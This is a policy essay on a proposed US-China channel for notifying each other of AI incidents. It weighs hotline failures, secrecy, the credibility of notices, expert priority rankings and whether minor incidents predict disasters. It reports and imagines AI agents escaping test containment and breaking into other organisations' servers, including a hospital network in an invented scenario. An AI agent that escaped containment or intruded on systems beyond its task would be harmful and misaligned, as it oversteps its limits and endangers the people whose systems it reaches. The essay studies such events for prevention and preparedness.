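On this reading, neither of OpenAI's best-known break-ins would clearly meet the IAPS definition, although a foreign government could easily have mistaken the larger one for an attack. Triolo's trigger would cover both but also produce many trivial messages, because agents now stray onto other people's systems fairly often. The two governments could report minor cases in a monthly summary and save immediate notices for events that the other side might mistake for an attack. The summaries would also give the staff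 something to exchange between emergencies.

### Why earlier lines failed

The United States and China already have a hotline between Beijing and Washington and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Elmgren and Koh describe four occasions when these lines were of little use.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | Calls to Beijing went unanswered |
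| 2001 | American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan | Calls went unanswered again |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China cancelled several military dialogues and left the defence link idle |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon flew over the United States | China left the defence link idle |

A faster telephone line would not have helped in 1999 or 2001 if no one in Beijing was willing to answer. An official who answers a call has to say something, possibly before the leaders have decided on a position. A written notice avoids this problem because the recipient can read it without replying. Such a notice is enough to report that an agent has escaped and its developer is shutting it down, but not to negotiate an end to a crisis.

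The defence link is also slow, because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice. OpenAI's agents took over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. If a similar attack spread between the United States and China, and an official requested a call as soon as it began, the conversation would start at least 35 hours after the agents had taken control. Permanent staff at both ends would largely solve this at little cost.

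Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because they expect military institutions to be more sensitive to political shocks. The events of 2022 support this only in part, because China also suspended civilian talks on climate change and civilian cooperation against drug trafficking. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw earlier AI talks much as it had seen the climate talks, as a technical discussion that also helped to stabilise the relationship. This is worrying because if China holds AI talks partly to show that relations are good, it could suspend them to signal that relations have worsened.

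The maritime talks that inspired the second design have the same weakness. China's military stopped attending in August 2022, and the meetings resumed in April 2024. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* says the two sides have met twice a year since then. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, and that a separate military group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. The familiar format probably made it easier to restart the talks, but it did not keep them going when tension was highest.

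The two IAPS designs are compatible, and the record suggests adopting both but keeping them administratively separate. Officials could then cancel a meeting to make a political point without switching off the line. Similarly, the United States and Russia have continued to exchange notices of missile launches after their larger nuclear agreements broke down. The AI channel currently has no such protection. It came out of the trade talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

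### Secrecy, mistrust and missing reports

Even a working channel could give away secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that information that reassures a rival often also exposes something valuable. Records of how a data centre uses its chips might show that a country is keeping an agreement, but also how its best laboratory works and how quickly it could expand a military programme. The argument concerns the monitoring of training runs, which requires far more information than a notice about one incident, but it also applies to a long series of notices. Twenty notices about escaped agents could together show which developers run the riskiest tests and how long each takes to notice a problem. A notice from a victim also shows what the victim's defences can detect.

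Daley's partial remedy is to design the exchange so that the sender can separate the necessary fact from the information around it and check what the other side receives. For incident notices, this would mean a short standard form that could name the affected network and explain how to remove the intruder, but leave out how the model works and what the developer was testing. Elmgren and Koh suggest starting from existing templates, including one from the OECD.

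Secrecy is a much stronger objection to sharing warnings about capability jumps than about escaped agents. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to warn its rival. An escaped agent offers no such advantage, so the main drawback of admitting to one is embarrassment.

A second objection is that the two governments do not trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replies in The Straits Times that an incident channel does not require strategic trust, only that both governments accept that their countries are vulnerable. Long-running unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua on AI and national security support his view. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), mutual interest sustained the talks even when tension was high.

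Mutual interest can explain why two rivals keep talking. It does not explain why one should believe a particular message. Suppose Chinese officials find an American intruder in a network and think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If the American government were innocent, it would say "this was an accident" 90 per cent of the time. If it were guilty, it would say the same thing 80 per cent of the time. The message should raise the officials' estimate that it was an accident only from 50 to 53 per cent:

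0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Suppose the message lists every entry point, stolen password and copied file. An innocent government might provide this list 60 per cent of the time, after the developer had searched its records. A guilty one would rarely do so, perhaps 5 per cent of the time, because the list would end its operation. Receiving the list should therefore raise the estimated probability of innocence to about 92 per cent. The evidence that helps the victim most is also the most convincing. The list is not conclusive, since a guilty government could hand over most of its access and keep the best part. A promise to stop the attack at a certain time is much less persuasive, because keeping it shows only that the sender controls the attacker.

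Politics could damage the channel before anyone uses it. American officials may worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh answer that neither side can bargain this way if both feel similarly threatened, and they see signs that both are starting to feel that way. Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have changed the Trump administration's view of advanced AI. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

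That reply explains why both governments agreed to a channel in September, but is less reassuring about a crisis. Both countries presumably wanted to avoid war in 2001 too, yet the calls went unanswered. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) offers more practical protection. It proposes limiting the talks to shared technical risks, keeping export controls off the agenda, and sending technical experts along with senior officials. Keeping export controls out will be difficult while the same two men lead the talks on both trade and AI.

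The most serious objection is that the governments may not know about an escaped agent and so have nothing to send. Triolo argues that both countries first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, and the existing rules have large gaps. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor domestic information could cause confusion, but they would set up the channel now because waiting for mature reporting systems might take too long. They are right about the timing, since the governments can develop the channel and the reporting systems together, and officials can learn from early mistakes on small incidents.

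The channel could make weak reporting more dangerous, because Chinese officials may treat the absence of a message as evidence that an attack was deliberate. If developers notice only half of their escapes within a day, silence on the first day after an accident is at least as likely as a message. Both governments should tell each other plainly that silence does not prove an attack was deliberate.

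### One incident, hour by hour

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. The following scenario is invented, but most of its steps resemble events of 2026.

An American developer is testing AI agents on a medical research task. Several escape from the test and break into the network of a hospital group in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. While looking for data, they lock out the administrators, and the hospitals' laboratory and booking systems stop working. American and Chinese warships are holding exercises nearby.

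| Hour | What should happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents enter the network | |
| 3 | The systems stop, and the hospitals tell Chinese authorities within an hour | Staff take it for an ordinary fault |
| 5 | A monitoring tool alerts the developer | On-call staff let the test continue, as OpenAI's did in June |
| 8 | Chinese analysts trace the traffic to rented American servers but reserve judgement | They conclude that the US military is preparing for war |
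| 10 | The developer stops the agents and calls CAISI | Its lawyers want to investigate first |
| 12 | CAISI and the State Department decide to notify China | Officials disagree about the threshold or wait for certainty |
| 14 | A notice reaches the Cyberspace Administration | China has suspended the channel because of the exercises |
| 16 | Chinese analysts find the traces that the notice describes | The list is incomplete, or nobody with technical skill reads it |
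| 18 | China's leaders hear that it was probably an accident, and wait | They do not believe it and retaliate |

The notice could be short. It would identify the network and time of entry, say that nobody had ordered the intrusion, list the traces it left, state whether the agents were still running, and name someone who could answer questions at any hour. If the agents had reached nuclear command systems, the staff should also alert both presidents' offices immediately. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication about such an incident should quickly reach the leaders.

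To see where the scheme is weakest, suppose the developer recognises the escape in time with probability 0.5 and then tells the government promptly with probability 0.8. Officials send a notice in time with probability 0.7, it reaches someone able to act on it with probability 0.7, and Chinese leaders believe it with probability 0.6. The chance that the whole sequence works is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.12

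The channel mainly affects the third and fourth steps. If clear thresholds and permanent staff made both certain, the chance of success would double to 24 per cent. Most of the remaining failures would happen because the developer had not noticed the escape or the Chinese leaders did not believe the explanation.

Chinese officials could improve these odds by contacting the United States first. In this scenario the hospitals know something is wrong two hours before the developer does, just as Hugging Face found its intruder before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. At hour 8 Beijing could send the addresses and times of the suspicious traffic and ask whether an American developer recognised them. CAISI could pass the question to the few companies able to run such agents. If this raised the developer's chance of recognising the escape in time from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance of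 success would rise from 12 to 19 per cent with the other steps unchanged.

If American spies were behind the intrusion, asking about it would tell them that China had detected them. Washington would also need a way to reply without exposing its intelligence work. If it denied involvement whenever it was innocent and said nothing when its own spies were responsible, its silence would amount to a confession. A better rule would be to acknowledge every question but give a substantive answer only to admit an accident. Beijing would learn less from each reply, because a bare acknowledgement could mean espionage, an ordinary crime or an accident that nobody had yet found.

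A notice could be useful even if China's leaders only half believed it. Their analysts could check the list of traces within hours, and waiting for the result would carry little risk unless the leaders expected a second attack before then.

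## Should notifications come before rarer and worse dangers?

A line for reporting AI incidents costs little, but negotiating it takes time that officials could spend preparing for an epidemic or working out limits on AI development. Rankings of dangers don't show how much any measure would help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures instead.

### How experts ranked the measures

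The agenda came out in July 2026, mainly from RAND and from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The team interviewed five of the 30 experts it had invited and drew up 60 possible projects. Fourteen people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then added ideas at a workshop. The team merged duplicates, which left 68 projects, and the participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts in each area.

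Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a much steeper scale, on which a 1 counts as −10, a 2 as 0, a 3 as 1, a 4 as 10 and a 5 as 100. They chose these values to match the wording of the guide they had given the experts. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which shares the credit equally with those already under way. The table shows seven of the 68 projects. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the original ratings, which measures how much experts disagreed. Across all 68, the standard deviation ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89.

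| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | 1.12 |
| Government threat intelligence for AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Frameworks for what AI agents may do and access | 46.00 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Better organisations for sharing information | 37.89 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
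| Recommendations for responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Online hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | 1.06 |

The agenda ranks "information and incident sharing" second for importance, behind only the deterrence strategy, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The heading combines threat intelligence, sharing organisations and incident reporting, and different projects account for the two rankings. Threat intelligence, which governments would send to companies, came second for importance. Incident reporting, in which companies send the messages, came twelfth at best for importance. It came sixth for cost-effectiveness only because the team left out a higher-scoring project that it had already listed under importance.

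A one-point change in a single expert's rating could also have changed the order at the top. The published figures fit nine ratings for the deterrence strategy (four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2) and twelve for threat intelligence (five 5s, six 4s and a 3). Threat intelligence would have come a clear first, with 54.25, if one expert had given it a 5 instead of a 4, and fifth, with 39.25, if one had given it a 4 instead of a 5. On the original scale, threat intelligence averages 4.33 and the deterrence strategy 4.00, so deterrence came first only because of the steeper scale.

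The team's definition of cost-effectiveness favours easy projects. The resource hub's importance score was lower than the value of a single 4, but the hub ranked first because it would take little effort and had few competitors. Dividing the credit among existing efforts makes sense for projects that duplicate one another, but less so for reporting schemes, which become more useful to each member as others join.

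Gekker and colleagues disclose that several recommendations could bring business to Irregular, and others to a start-up that one of them co-founded. They do not list incident sharing among these, so that result is less suspect than the results on auditing and testing. A bigger limitation for officials is that the experts judged importance only for AI security, and neither top-ten list includes a vaccine stockpile or a limit on development.

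Specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have also supported notifications in a broad sense. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 72 per cent of 42 such experts wanted confidence-building measures specific to AI, such as sharing information about its use in nuclear command systems. This doesn't show that they would put these measures ahead of others.

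### What a warning scheme is worth

An official can compare notification schemes for two routes by estimating the yearly benefit of each:

benefit = likelihood × severity × share of cases with a usable warning × share of harm then avoided

A usable warning is one that somebody can still act on. Suppose a common danger has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, while a rare one has a 0.5 per cent chance and would cost $1,000 billion. The expected losses are $100 million and $5 billion a year, so the rare danger's is 50 times larger. But people notice the common danger early in most cases and know what to do about it. In billions of dollars, the benefits are:

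common: 0.10 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03

rare: 0.005 × 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.025

The scheme for the common danger is slightly better, because it is worth $30 million a year and the scheme for the rare danger is worth $25 million. If usable warnings of the rare danger came in 10 per cent of cases instead of 5, its scheme would be worth $50 million a year and would rank first. All these numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the 5 per cent for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a ranking that depends on whether the figure is 5 or 10 per cent is little better than a guess.

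Running costs and false alarms reduce both benefits, and false alarms usually outnumber real ones. Suppose the common scheme raises 100 false alarms a year and each costs $50,000 to check. The rare scheme raises one every two years, but officials respond by shutting down services, which costs $20 million each time. Officials could double the rare scheme's usable warnings by loosening the trigger, but this would raise false alarms to two a year. A better detector could provide the same gain without that increase.

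| $ million a year | Common | Rare | Rare, looser trigger | Rare, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 30 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Running cost | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| **Net benefit** | **20** | **10** | **5** | **35** |

A false alarm can also cause the disaster it warns about, for example if a government believes a mistaken report of an attack and retaliates. If the rare scheme added a 1 in 40,000 chance each year of a $1,000 billion disaster, the added risk alone would cancel its $25 million benefit. This is a good reason to require confirmation before anyone takes irreversible action on a warning.

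### Why notifications might come first

A notification line needs a form, a few trained staff at each end and an agreed list of triggers. Governments can set one up without a large budget or a new law, and can abandon it if it fails. Most of the projects that experts in Gekker and colleagues' study considered more important than incident reporting scored far lower than it on cost-effectiveness.

A government that reports its own escaped agent also has some reason to expect a rival to do the same. If the rival stays silent, the government has lost little and can stop reporting. It might lose much more if it halted AI development while the rival secretly continued.

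Routine use shows whether a communication line works. If 100 ordinary messages all arrive and get a prompt answer, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. Nobody can test a pandemic plan 100 times. However, those messages test the line only on ordinary days, and Beijing left American calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001 for political rather than technical reasons.

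*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) goes further by suggesting that agencies sort incident types by how they spread. Types that are rare or have never occurred might need only passive "horizon scanning", while agencies would immediately assign investigators to those that are expanding rapidly. This would keep agencies from investigating every alarming headline. But frequency alone is a poor guide, since even one case of smallpox must be reported.

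Perhaps the most important argument is that common incidents may reveal the causes of rare disasters. In the example above, the rare danger's expected loss is $5 billion a year. If reports of small incidents led developers to repair faults that account for 0.6 per cent of that loss, the repairs would be worth $30 million, as much as the common scheme's whole direct benefit. Repairs that removed 5 per cent would be worth $250 million. But if the scheme's success made officials complacent and raised the rare danger by 0.6 per cent, the scheme would do no good overall.

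### Whether small incidents predict disasters

In the 1930s the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich concluded that each major injury at work follows about 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Many companies inferred that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. Later researchers have tested the general idea on other records.

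Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, studied 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each additional near miss was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of a fatal accident the following year, and each permanently disabling injury with odds more than six times as high. Much of this was because mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. After adjusting for hours worked and for the other types of incident, the increases fell to 2 per cent for a near miss and 37 per cent for a disabling injury, and less serious injuries no longer predicted fatal accidents.

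Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, found a similar increase of 3 per cent per near miss in an overlapping set of mines. At that rate, a mine with ten more near misses than another of the same size would have about 34 per cent higher odds of a fatal accident. That helps an inspector choose which mine to visit, but the researchers measured whether anyone died, not how many. They counted the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, as one fatal event. Their result therefore cannot show that near misses predict the worst disasters, which matter most here.

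*Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared major American airlines between 1990 and early 1996. Here, by contrast, airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths (a correlation of −0.10), and the link was stronger for serious non-fatal accidents (−0.34). Incidents surely do not protect passengers, but a careful airline may report more of them, just as a developer with good monitoring publishes more cases of misbehaving agents. Fatal crashes were also so rare that chance could explain all the differences in death rates between the large airlines. The result is a strong reason not to rank companies by their incident counts, but it does not show that nothing could be learned from the incidents themselves.

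The content of reports can matter far more than their number. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reports that helicopters and commercial aircraft had 15,214 close encounters near the airport in just over three years before the collision. In 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, or about two a month. These were precursors in the strictest sense, because they involved the same kinds of aircraft in the same airspace as the collision.

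The warnings failed because nobody with authority acted on them. According to FlightGlobal, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have used at any time. The FAA had also ignored recommendations from local air traffic controllers, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). A scheme that collected 15,000 reports would have looked very active in its annual statistics even if the reports had changed nothing.

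Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, managers had been watching the wrong incidents. According to a Department of Energy (2007) advisory, BP judged the danger of a major accident by its rate of personal injuries, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". The rate of falls and cuts has little to do with the risk of overfilling a tower with flammable liquid. BP did track some more relevant figures, but its reporting system combined data from different refineries as it moved up the company, so senior managers could miss a problem at any one site.

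Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026), tested an alternative at 31 utility and construction organisations. Inspectors looked for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as suspended loads, and checked whether each had a safeguard that would work even if a worker made a mistake. Organisations where more of these hazards had such safeguards suffered fewer serious injuries and deaths over the long term. The study shows only a correlation, but the mechanism is hard to doubt. A developer could similarly report what share of its tests with dangerous hacking agents run inside containment that would hold after one human error, which would be more informative than a count of minor incidents such as agents opening the wrong web page.

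The precursor argument therefore holds when a small incident and a disaster share a cause, and when someone investigates that cause and can order a repair. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got around OpenAI's containment, and the same weakness could contribute to a lasting loss of control. A rise in AI-assisted fraud is almost no evidence about the chance of an engineered epidemic. A novice getting past a model's biological safeguards is a better precursor of one, even if it happens only once a year.

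### Dangers that leave little time to warn

In the worked example, the rare danger accounts for 98 per cent of the combined expected loss. Even a perfect scheme for the common danger could save at most $100 million a year and would leave $5 billion of expected loss. This is the main reason not to begin with notifications and leave everything else until later.

Some disasters might give no usable warning. An AI system might behave well until people could no longer stop it, or a new virus might spread widely before anyone recognised it. In those cases, only measures that made the event less likely or less harmful would help.

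Voluntary schemes may also weaken as the stakes rise. CNAS (2025) expects the existing arrangements between American AI companies and the government to be insufficient, because transparency will cost companies more over time. A company might readily report a clumsy break-in by an agent, but hesitate to report a discovery worth billions of dollars or a fault that could lead regulators to shut down its best model. If so, a good record of reporting small incidents would be weak evidence of how the company would act in the cases that matter most.

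Success can make people less watchful. On the night of the Washington collision, the helicopter's crew told the controller that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. Pilots near the airport often did this, and it had nearly always worked. According to Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that history made it harder for a busy controller to notice that this time was different. Similarly, Peter Madsen and colleagues found that airlines changed their procedures after accidents, but after near misses only if the danger was obvious (The Daily Universe, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* adds that airlines may take an averted collision as proof that their safety systems work.

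Governments could make the same mistake with an AI incident line that had handled dozens of minor break-ins smoothly. No direct evidence shows that hotlines have this effect, and the nuclear powers kept many other precautions after setting up their hotlines. Regular exercises in which the line fails would be an inexpensive protection.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of two competitors to argue that a limited disaster might not persuade companies and governments to slow down, though many people hope it would. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to each side, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster would hurt both equally whoever caused it. A frightening incident makes both sides expect a worse disaster, but this lowers the value of winning and losing by the same amount, so winning is still better by 10. If each side also thinks its own AI is safer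 than its rival's, the incident gives it another reason to get there first.

The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that neither side will pay for the damage it causes. It allows for the possibility that a severe enough incident could lead governments to change this, for instance by making developers liable. The break-ins of 2026 helped bring about talks between the United States and China, but developers resumed work within days or weeks. Notifications can show governments that a race is dangerous without giving either side a reason to leave it.

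### Putting resilience or limits first

Some researchers would put resilience ahead of warnings. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that many existing approaches focus on controlling what AI systems can do and who can use them, and argues that society should also adapt to systems already spreading. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues for adaptation because users can cheaply remove the safeguards from some models, and because many dangerous abilities are also useful, so developers cannot simply delete them. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer from criminals, runaway agents and hostile states, whether or not anyone sends a warning.

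Resilience also appeals to people who distrust drastic measures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the drawbacks of extraordinary restrictions on new technology and proposes ways to improve resilience without them. It acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for this. That is a serious weakness, since a country that neglects its hospitals in normal times will not necessarily improve them because of AI.

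*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) objects to ranking dangers at all, because experts' estimates of when powerful AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude and new abilities can appear abruptly. It proposes that governments imagine many different crises and ask what each would require. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers tonight, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency switch the computers off? Planners could then build the capacities that many scenarios require. Dutch flood planners and the US military already use similar methods. But a limited budget would still force planners to choose among the scenarios.

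This approach would also make notifications more valuable, because response capacity raises the share of harm that a warning averts. In the worked example, raising that share by ten percentage points on both routes would add $6 million a year to the value of the common scheme and $25 million to that of the rare one. Developers can help build this capacity before an incident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a method for finding the ways that people and systems can lose control of a process. It suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with governments, which could use them to write response plans and run exercises. The experts who ranked the security projects rated incident response much less important than incident reporting, which is hard to justify if nobody can act on the reports.

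Supporters of limits on development base their case on dangers that leave no time for a warning or a response. If a disaster would be irreversible, the only protection is to make it less likely. In the example, a limit that reduced the likelihood of the rare danger by a tenth would be worth $500 million a year, far more than either notification scheme. But it would delay useful medicines and other benefits, and a state that complied would need a way to check that its rivals were complying too. Limits could easily be the most valuable measure, but waiting for them could still be a mistake, because governments may take years to agree on them or never agree.

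*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems began to improve AI very quickly. It points out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, and would come too late if governments waited for dangerous abilities to appear before starting. Its recommendations include funding medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats. A notification line takes months to set up, so a short delay in starting one does less harm.

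The order of work therefore depends on how much each delay costs. Suppose the same small team must negotiate an incident line, which takes six months, and launch a programme of medical countermeasures, which takes three. The line would save $20 million a year, and the programme would save $100 million a year, or 2 per cent of the rare danger's expected loss. Starting with the line would delay the programme by six months and lose $50 million, while starting with the programme would delay the line by three months and lose $5 million, so the programme should come first. But if the rare danger were 20 times less likely, the programme would save only $5 million a year, delaying it by six months would lose $2.5 million, and the team should negotiate the line first.
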